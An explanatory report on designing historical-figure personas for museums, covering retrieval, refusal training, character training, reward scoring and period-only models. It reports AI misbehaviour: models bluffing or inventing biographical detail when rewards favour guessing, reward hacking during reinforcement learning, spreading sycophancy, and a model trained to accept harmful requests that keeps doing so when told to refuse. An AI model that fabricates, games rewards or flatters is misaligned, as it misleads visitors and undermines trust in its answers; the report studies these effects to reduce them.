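HistFig displays the retrieved passages beside each answer so that students can check the persona, but this only helps if they read them. Several students told Du that they accepted answers they had expected and scrutinised only those that challenged them. Sources can also make an answer seem more credible than it is. Werner (2026), in *AI’s Personas and Historical Knowledge*, compared several ways of getting models to answer history textbook questions and found that an answer could appear well grounded even when it told a coherent story centred on a wrong fact.

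Other projects label what the sources don't establish. *What Gets Lost When Memory Becomes Media?* (2026) describes a system that turns oral histories into images. The system instructs a model to list inferences the testimony doesn't support and to mark uncertain details. A developer could give a Curie persona a similar list, so that it would decline a question about her breakfast.

*Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026), a simulation of Iron Age life, classifies details that its characters invent as "plausible narrative expansion", even when a character mentions a real tribe, the Atuatuci, that wasn't in the material supplied to the model. This is the right way to treat a lucky guess, since a real name doesn't make the rest of the story true. But the label appears in the researchers' account of the simulation, whereas a museum would have to show it to visitors during the conversation.

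### Ordinary questions and thin records

A persona that can only repeat its sources will often be unable to answer. *How to Make Museums More Interactive?* (2025) reports on a chatbot that answered questions at an art exhibition for a month. Only about 20% of the 727 queries it received were strictly on topic. The chatbot was not playing a historical figure, but visitors would probably ask a Curie persona off-topic questions too. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes a persona of the Danish artist Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen so restricted that the museum printed cards suggesting questions it could answer.

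A developer could reduce this drawback by requiring sources only for claims about the person's life and times. The persona could then greet visitors, ask them questions and explain ideas more freely. Opinions would remain difficult, because a visitor who hears what Curie thought of a colleague will take it as a fact about Curie.

Retrieval helps most when the model knows little about the person it is playing, provided that documents about that person exist. *BaiJia* (Bai, Kang and Fan, 2024) compiled biographical records for 19,281 people from five Chinese dynasties, many of them obscure, and compared how well eight models played them with and without the records. With the records, Llama 3.1 8B's score for consistency with the character rose from 3.58 to 4.50, and the much larger Qwen2.5 72B's rose from 4.30 to 4.78. The evaluation rates role-play quality, with other categories covering traits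 such as charm, so it doesn't measure how many false claims the records prevented.

One example does involve a checkable fact. A persona of the Yuan dynasty poet Bai Ben should be able to name "Parrot Song: The Fisherman" when asked which of his literary works he is proudest of. Baichuan-NPC, a model specialised for role-play, invented a poem called "Ode to Snow", and Qwen2.5 7B said that his fame came from military strategy. After Bai, Kang and Fan gave Qwen the biographical record and fine-tuned it on dialogues, it named the right work. The example doesn't separate the effect of the record from that of the fine-tuning, though the record alone would probably have been enough, since it put the title in the prompt.

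The records include family relations for only 44% of the people, official appointments for 53% and historical events for 2%. Every person has ten dialogues, but GPT-4o mini wrote them all. If a developer added those dialogues to a retrieval collection, the persona could cite an invented conversation as its source.

Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola recommend at least 500 pages of material for a persona like their Van Gogh, and they expect their method to work best for Western figures of the eighteenth to twentieth centuries. A small museum may have only one folder on the founder of the local mill. The museum could put the whole folder into the prompt and skip the search, but the persona would still have to decline most questions about the founder's life.

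## Training models to be both faithful and truthful

A model can learn what the founder of a mill did from a folder of documents, but the documents don't determine how it responds when they don't contain the answer. Developers influence that response by choosing the model's training examples and which answers to reward. Most role-play training has aimed to make characters convincing, which usually means having them answer whatever they are asked.

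### Memories written by a model

The models trained for *Character-LLM* (Shao et al., 2023) are long out of date, but the method shows how training a model on a person's life can go wrong. Shao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 each person's Wikipedia page in chunks and had it list scenes that were "highly likely to have occurred", then expand each scene into a script. They fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on each person's scenes so that Newton's memories would not mix with Caesar's.

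GPT-3.5 wrote 663,000 words of scenes for the Beethoven persona from one encyclopedia article, so it must have invented nearly all of the dialogue. Shao and colleagues trained the persona model on these scenes for up to ten passes. They deliberately let it overfit, or memorise its training examples instead of only picking up general patterns, because the answers had seemed better in early trials. The persona therefore learned conversations that never took place about as thoroughly as it learned the facts of Beethoven's life.

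The training data also included fewer than 100 "protective" scenes per character, in which someone keeps asking about things that don't fit the character's identity and the character reacts with bewilderment. The Beethoven persona trained without these scenes answered a question about writing a sorting program in Python, while the one trained with them said it didn't understand the question. The personas also turned away new questions of this kind, which is a good result for so few examples.

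But protective scenes only cover knowledge that Beethoven couldn't have had, not facts he knew but the model never learned, such as what he ate on a particular morning. For questions about those facts, the model can draw only on the ordinary scenes, which are full of invented detail.

Shao and colleagues interviewed nine characters with 1,307 questions. GPT-3.5 scored the answers for personality, values, memory, stability and "hallucination", which here meant showing knowledge or skills that the character would not have. The trained personas beat two prompted models of the same size on every measure except values, and scored about the same as ChatGPT.

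None of the five scores measures truth. The memory score comes closest, but it rewards "precise and detailed knowledge" about the character's life. GPT-3.5 had also written the scenes, so it may well have accepted a detailed false memory.

One of the published answers appears to contain a false memory. When asked about his parents, the model trained to play Beethoven said that his mother had helped him during his early years in Vienna, where she worked as a seamstress. Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. Shao and colleagues present the answer as a success because it describes his father's harshness through memories and emotions, as a real person might.

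The seamstress could come from one of the training scenes, or the model could have generated her when it answered. Vicuna, one of the prompted models, gave the name of Beethoven's father as Ludwig instead of Johann, so small models could get the family wrong without training on invented scenes. Shao and colleagues published their data, so anyone could check by searching Beethoven's scenes for her.

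Even if she isn't there, the scenes may have encouraged the model to invent. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucinations at first and increase them later, according to OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination. Plausibly, training a model to state things it didn't previously know teaches it to state things it doesn't know. Ten passes through hundreds of thousands of invented words seem likely to have that effect, though Shao and colleagues did not test for it.

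A developer could keep the format and remove most of the risk by building scenes from letters and diaries. Some scenes should also show the person declining to answer a question because no record of the answer survives.

### Teaching a persona when to decline

Later work has trained personas to refuse a wider range of questions. In *Tell Me What You Don't Know*, Liu, An and colleagues (2025) built, mostly with GPT-4o, a set of questions for characters from novels. The character should answer the ordinary questions and refuse or correct the others, such as a question to Gandalf, the wizard from *The Lord of the Rings*, about Harry Potter's aunt. The hardest questions contain a false premise about the character's own story or concern an event the character missed.

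Researchers compared an ordinary persona prompt with three remedies on four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters, while LoRA trains 5 to 7 million added ones and leaves the originals unchanged. The third remedy, representation editing, involves no training. For each character, it computes the average difference between the model's activations on questions the character should refuse and on questions it should answer. When the activations for a new question already point far enough in the direction of refusal, the method adds more of that difference, which makes the model more likely to refuse.

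GPT-4o graded the replies from 0 to 2 on nine aspects of role-play. These are averages over the four models:

| Type of question | Prompt only | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Representation editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 1.87 | 1.75 | 1.72 | 1.86 |
| About another story | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| Contradicts the character's profile | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| False premise about the character's story | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
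| Event the character missed | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

Fine-tuning made the personas almost perfect at rejecting questions about other stories, but three of the four models were already good at that. It helped much less with false premises, which matter more to someone who wants to learn about a real person's life. Both kinds of training made answers to ordinary questions worse, by about as much as they improved answers to false premises. Five readers of the novels graded one of the models, Llama 3 8B, and scored its handling of false premises at 1.16 both before and after full fine-tuning.

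A model playing Gandalf, for instance, agrees that he recommended the Prancing Pony inn to Frodo, when in the book it was Tom Bombadil. Liu and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to the models' activations. The classifiers easily identified questions about another story but had much more trouble identifying false premises. A model that doesn't detect the mistake has no cue to refuse. The same would apply to a model playing Beethoven if a user called Karl Amenda his violin teacher. Training can give the model a polite way to object, but it also needs accurate information about who taught Beethoven.

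That points to a problem with the training answers. GPT-4o wrote them from summaries of the novels, and much smaller models were then trained to give them. When an answer relied on a fact that a smaller model hadn't learned, the training taught it to answer confidently without a basis.

A method called R-tuning avoids this by basing the training on what the model can already answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes how developers first find the questions that a model can't answer correctly, then train it to respond to those with a refusal, such as "I don't know".

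For a Curie persona, a developer would ask the model a long list of questions about her life and check its answers against a biography. Each question the model got wrong would become a training example in which the persona declines to answer. So would each question about an unrecorded detail, whatever the model had said. The refusals should be in character. The developer would have to repeat this for each new model, because a list made for a small model would train a large one to decline questions it can answer correctly.

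### Open Character Training, step by step

Refusal training changes how a persona handles particular questions, while character training is meant to change its whole personality. Maiya and colleagues trained three small open models to adopt eleven personas, none of them historical. Each persona had a constitution containing statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

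The first stage of training uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to push the model towards the answers of a teacher model given the constitution, GLM 4.5 Air, and away from the model's own answers. A penalty discourages it from straying too far from the original model. In the second stage, the model describes itself 10,000 times, in response to ten different prompts, and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. The training ends with fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts.

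The second stage makes the character more stable. Maiya and colleagues had the original model answer a question in its usual voice, then asked the trained model to "tell me more". They measured how well a classifier could identify the persona from the follow-up. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.79 without the second stage and 0.95 with it, where 1 is perfect.

For a historical persona, both stages could reward fabrication. Suppose the prompt is a question about what Curie ate on the day of her first Nobel Prize. The teacher, playing Curie, describes bread and tea, while the untrained model replies that no record survives. DPO then trains the model to favour bread and tea over the honest answer, because it treats the teacher's answer as the preferred one whether or not it is true.

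In the second stage, one of the prompts is a request for "a long Wikipedia-style biography about yourself". The Llama model with a nonchalant persona made up the claim that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". That is harmless in a joke about a chatbot, but a model with a Curie persona that wrote a thousand biographies of itself would probably invent many details of her life and then be trained on them.

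Maiya and colleagues also ran the models through TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, before and after training. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Original | Flourishing persona | Loving persona | Misaligned persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

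The misaligned persona's low scores are expected, since its constitution includes instructions to mislead people. Maiya and colleagues say that no other persona caused a notable loss, but Qwen lost about seven points with each of the two benevolent ones. That is roughly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. One of the two, "flourishing", has a constitution that describes a candid assistant that tells hard truths. The other two models changed little, and Qwen improved on some other tests, so the loss may be particular to that model and test. Still, a constitution that mentions honesty doesn't guarantee more accurate answers.

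Sturgeon and colleagues used this pipeline for their historical figures, and it shifted what Llama represented as true more than ordinary fine-tuning did. A developer who wants the stable character without the false biography could check the teacher's answers and the self-descriptions against sources before training on them. The developer could also add prompts about unrecorded details, with answers in which the teacher stays in character while declining to answer.

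### How the reward sets the threshold for guessing

Preference training and reinforcement learning both depend on a judge, which may be a person, another model or a fixed rule. The judge's scoring determines how sure a model should be before it answers.

If a model gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and loses *L* points for a wrong answer, its average score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, where *p* is its chance of being right. Answering scores better than abstaining on average only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for *L* = 3.

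If there is no penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang made this point in OpenAI's 2025 paper, which compares models to students who bluff in exams. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. They propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust to them. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

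Role-play adds another incentive, because judges tend to like detail. Suppose the judge adds a bonus *b* to any vivid, specific answer, true or not. Answering now earns

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* + *b*

and is worthwhile when *p* exceeds (*L* − *b*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 3, a bonus of 1 lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%, and a bonus of 3 lowers it to zero. Here is the average score for answering three questions put to a Curie persona, with invented chances of being right:

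| Question | Chance of being right | No bonus | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of her first Nobel Prize | 99% | 0.96 | 1.96 | 3.96 |
| Who attended a minor lecture | 60% | −0.60 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| Her breakfast that day | 2% | −2.92 | −1.92 | 0.08 |

With the largest bonus, even the breakfast is worth inventing, although the penalty for a wrong answer hasn't changed.

Real judges probably do give confident answers a bonus. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and that the reward model, which is trained to predict their ratings, learns the same preference. Museum visitors are probably no stricter. In Copenhagen, most testers preferred Erik, a worker persona with no instructions to admit ignorance, to Lars, who kept saying he didn't know.

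#### Scoring an abstention in character

The simplest remedy is to give refusals points for style too. If a vivid, in-character refusal earns a bonus *a*, answering is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds (*L* − *b* + *a*)/(1 + *L*). When the two bonuses are equal, they cancel out, and with *L* = 3 the threshold returns to 75%. A model playing Curie that declines to describe her breakfast, saying she would rather talk about radium, should therefore score as well for style as one that describes it.

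The bonuses for vivid answers and vivid refusals have to be nearly equal. If a vivid answer gets 3 extra points and a vivid refusal only 1, answering becomes worthwhile at 25% confidence. If the refusal gets one point more than the answer, that threshold rises to 100% and the persona does best by never answering. Giving the bonus only for true answers, with nothing for refusals, doesn't work either, because a bonus of 3 puts the threshold at 3/7, or about 43%.

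The judge also has to check each claim against the sources and count unsupported claims as wrong. If it looks only for contradictions, it will miss fabrications that no source contradicts, such as an invented detail about what the persona ate for breakfast. It should check claims inside refusals in the same way. For example, if the Darwin persona denies ever having had a theory of heredity, the judge shouldn't count the reply as an abstention.

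A long answer can get the main fact right and surround it with invented ones. If one false claim makes the whole answer wrong, each added detail increases the risk. Five independent claims that are each 95% certain have a 77% chance of all being true, just above the 75% threshold. A sixth lowers the chance to 74%, so the model should leave it out.

True statements that the historical figure couldn't have known need a separate score from false ones. If a judge penalises both equally, training does not favour a correct anachronism over an invented fact. The right penalty for anachronisms depends on how the developer wants the persona to answer questions about things the figure couldn't have known.

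#### What rewards have done in practice

A model trained with rewards only for correct answers can keep guessing even when told that no answer is available. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested models that used a search tool but had no persona. On unanswerable questions, the tool sometimes returned a refusal with a reason instead of irrelevant passages. Three of the models then abstained 83.7% of the time on average, up from 24.4%. Search-R1, whose training rewarded exact matches with the right answer and never rewarded "unknown", abstained in under 1% of cases and gave wrong answers in 94%.

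The reward is a likely cause, but perhaps not the only one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also abstained only 3.2% of the time after the refusal. They responded better to an instruction in the prompt, which raised their rate to 17.3%. Since Anthropic's rewards for these models aren't public, the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of other differences between the models.

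Role-play training can also add knowledge that a model later loses. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) follows a model of 8 billion parameters through several stages. Fine-tuning on role-play data raised its domain knowledge score from 1.9% to 38.1%, and reinforcement learning left it at 34.3%. The next version in the series scored only 9.5% on domain knowledge, although its score on adversarial requests rose from 74.7 to 78.5. The final version's domain knowledge score recovered to 32.9%.

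All of these knowledge scores are multiples of 1/210, so the test probably had 210 questions. Chance could therefore explain the small drop after reinforcement learning, but not the drop to 9.5%. A team that measured only the model's resistance to adversarial requests would have mistaken the version that scored 9.5% for an improvement. Developers of historical personas therefore have reason to measure both biographical accuracy and character fidelity after every training stage.

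### Models that have read nothing later

A model trained only on old text doesn't have to be trained to ignore later events. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in 2026, was trained only on text written before about 1930. It can't describe the internet, but it may still be wrong about its own period.

*Chronologic*, which Underwood and colleagues published in September 2026, compares Talkie with modern models. It has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, such as diaries, textbooks, trial records and novels. Each question specifies a context, for example an American encyclopedia of 1897 or a history of Indian education by a nationalist physician. The correct answers come from the texts. Underwood and colleagues avoided famous authors, whose books modern models may have memorised.

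They scored the models in two ways. The first presents a model with the real answer and several wrong or anachronistic ones, and checks which it finds most probable. Talkie came first in every category. These are the percentages it and two other models got right:

| Model | Missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, trained on old text | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
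| Talkie's counterpart, trained on web text | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

Talkie and its web-trained counterpart are the same size, so the comparison suggests that training on old text helps. Part of the gain comes from style, because a modern model can assign a lower probability to a real Victorian sentence than to a wrong answer in modern English. This is how Qwen can do worse than random guessing.

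In the second method, the models wrote their own answers, as a persona has to, and Claude models compared those answers with the real ones. On the scale for the writing tasks, an average real answer gets 90 points, so 100 isn't a realistic target. A separate classifier measured how well the style matched the intended date.

| Model | Missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference | Match to date |
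|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

Talkie sounded right for its date but got more than three quarters of the knowledge and inference questions wrong. Its small size probably explains much of this, since the similarly small Qwen 2.5 7B scored 25.5. But a museum choosing a model today would get far better answers about 1890 from GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on later text too, than from a model trained on nothing written since 1930.

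The category also includes 62 questions that nobody could have answered at the time. One is about the advantages of the ferrite rod antenna from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio textbook, roughly two decades before such antennas existed. The right reply is "insufficient information", which the prompt explicitly allows. *Chronologic* reports no separate score for these questions. But if the 96.1% is a plain average over all 234 questions, GPT-6 Astra failed at most nine of them, so it declined at least 53 of the 62. A strong modern model can therefore keep to a period's knowledge when the prompt tells it how to decline.

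Training a model to write in a period voice can make the content of its answers worse. Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on only 340 examples from books of the period. The typical error in date fell from 27.5 years to 2.9, and the writing score rose by almost ten points, so a curator who judged by style alone would choose the fine-tuned version. But its score for missing text fell by 27 points, and its score for knowledge and inference fell by six, although the six-point drop is small enough to be chance.

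Even the best models still exaggerate when they imitate the past. Underwood and colleagues found misplaced "thees" and "thous" in the models' dialogue, and women more pious than those in the real novels. For a historical persona, such caricature is a factual problem as well as a stylistic one, because a visitor may conclude that Victorian women really talked that way. Reasoning models can often spot these faults. When *Chronologic* showed them their own weak answers next to real ones, they picked the real one 71% to 84% of the time. A developer could use that ability in training by having a model compare its drafts with real letters and rewarding the more authentic one, provided that something else checks the facts.

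*Chronologic* counts an answer as right if it fits the period, so outdated physics from a textbook can be marked correct. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model would tell the truth about Curie's life.

### Keeping a persona inside its frame

Training a model on old text can change its answers well outside the role the training was meant for. In an example from Marks, Lindsey and Olah, a model trained on archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38, though nobody had asked it to play a character. Researchers call this effect "weird generalization". The names were a narrow subject and were not false, but the model seems to have inferred from them that it was in the nineteenth century. A museum that fine-tunes a model on Darwin's letters and then uses it to answer science questions on its website could have the same problem.

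Whether a trained behaviour spreads depends partly on the prompt that accompanies the training examples. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, using fifteen system prompts. They trained a separate model for each combination of base model, behaviour and prompt, 120 in all, and measured how much more often each showed the behaviour under its training prompt than under other prompts.

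Behaviours learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, but those learned under a prompt that moved the model's internal state far from its default were more likely to stay limited to that prompt. The correlation between this distance and how limited the behaviour stayed was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that all of a model's personas share a default one, so training that changes the default affects every persona, while training under a distinctive prompt mostly changes only that prompt's persona.

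On this account, the bird names are close to the worst case if the examples came with no role. A developer should give every training example for Darwin a prompt that clearly sets up the role. The order of training matters too. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a "playful" persona to answer like the default assistant, the sycophancy it learned afterwards spread much further, and the gap between its training prompt and other prompts fell from 26.0 points to 5.6.

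A later instruction can't be relied on to undo such training. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, using no system prompt, and it then accepted all of them. When a prompt told it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%, compared with none for the original model. If a model learned period beliefs as its default in the same way, it might keep some of them even when told to use modern science.

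Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to contain the spread during training. Their method adds a penalty when training changes the model's responses under a chosen reference persona. In reinforcement learning, it cut reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the scoring, from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. A developer could use the ordinary assistant as the reference persona while training the Darwin persona. However, none of the four behaviours was a belief about the world, and beliefs may be harder to contain.

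Restricting training to certain parts of the model is a less certain remedy. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and measured how far this behavior spread to other topics. Ordinary adjustments, such as slower or shorter training, reduced the spread mainly by making the models learn less. Updating only the last three layers worked better for unsafe advice. Models trained this way could learn to give bad medical advice with less spread to questions about home repairs.

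For sycophancy, it made almost no difference which layers changed, and the behaviour spread to new topics at nearly full strength. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test period beliefs, which could follow either pattern. Some spread between topics is useful in a persona, and it does harm only when it continues outside the role. For example, a Darwin persona trained on letters about barnacles should still sound Victorian when a visitor asks about medicine.

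The most dependable safeguard is to keep the persona's training separate from the original model. LoRA stores the changes from training in a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged, so a museum can load the add-on for conversations with Darwin and remove it for everything else. The persona training then can't affect answers elsewhere, such as on the museum's website. It can still affect the answer when a visitor asks the Darwin persona to step out of character and explain heredity, because the add-on is still active.

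Developers can check whether a trained model keeps a persona's outdated beliefs by removing the persona prompt and asking how many US states there are, what causes cholera and how children inherit traits. In their main experiments, Sturgeon and colleagues left the persona prompt in place when they tested their trained models, so those results don't show whether the Darwin model would still defend the aether without the prompt.
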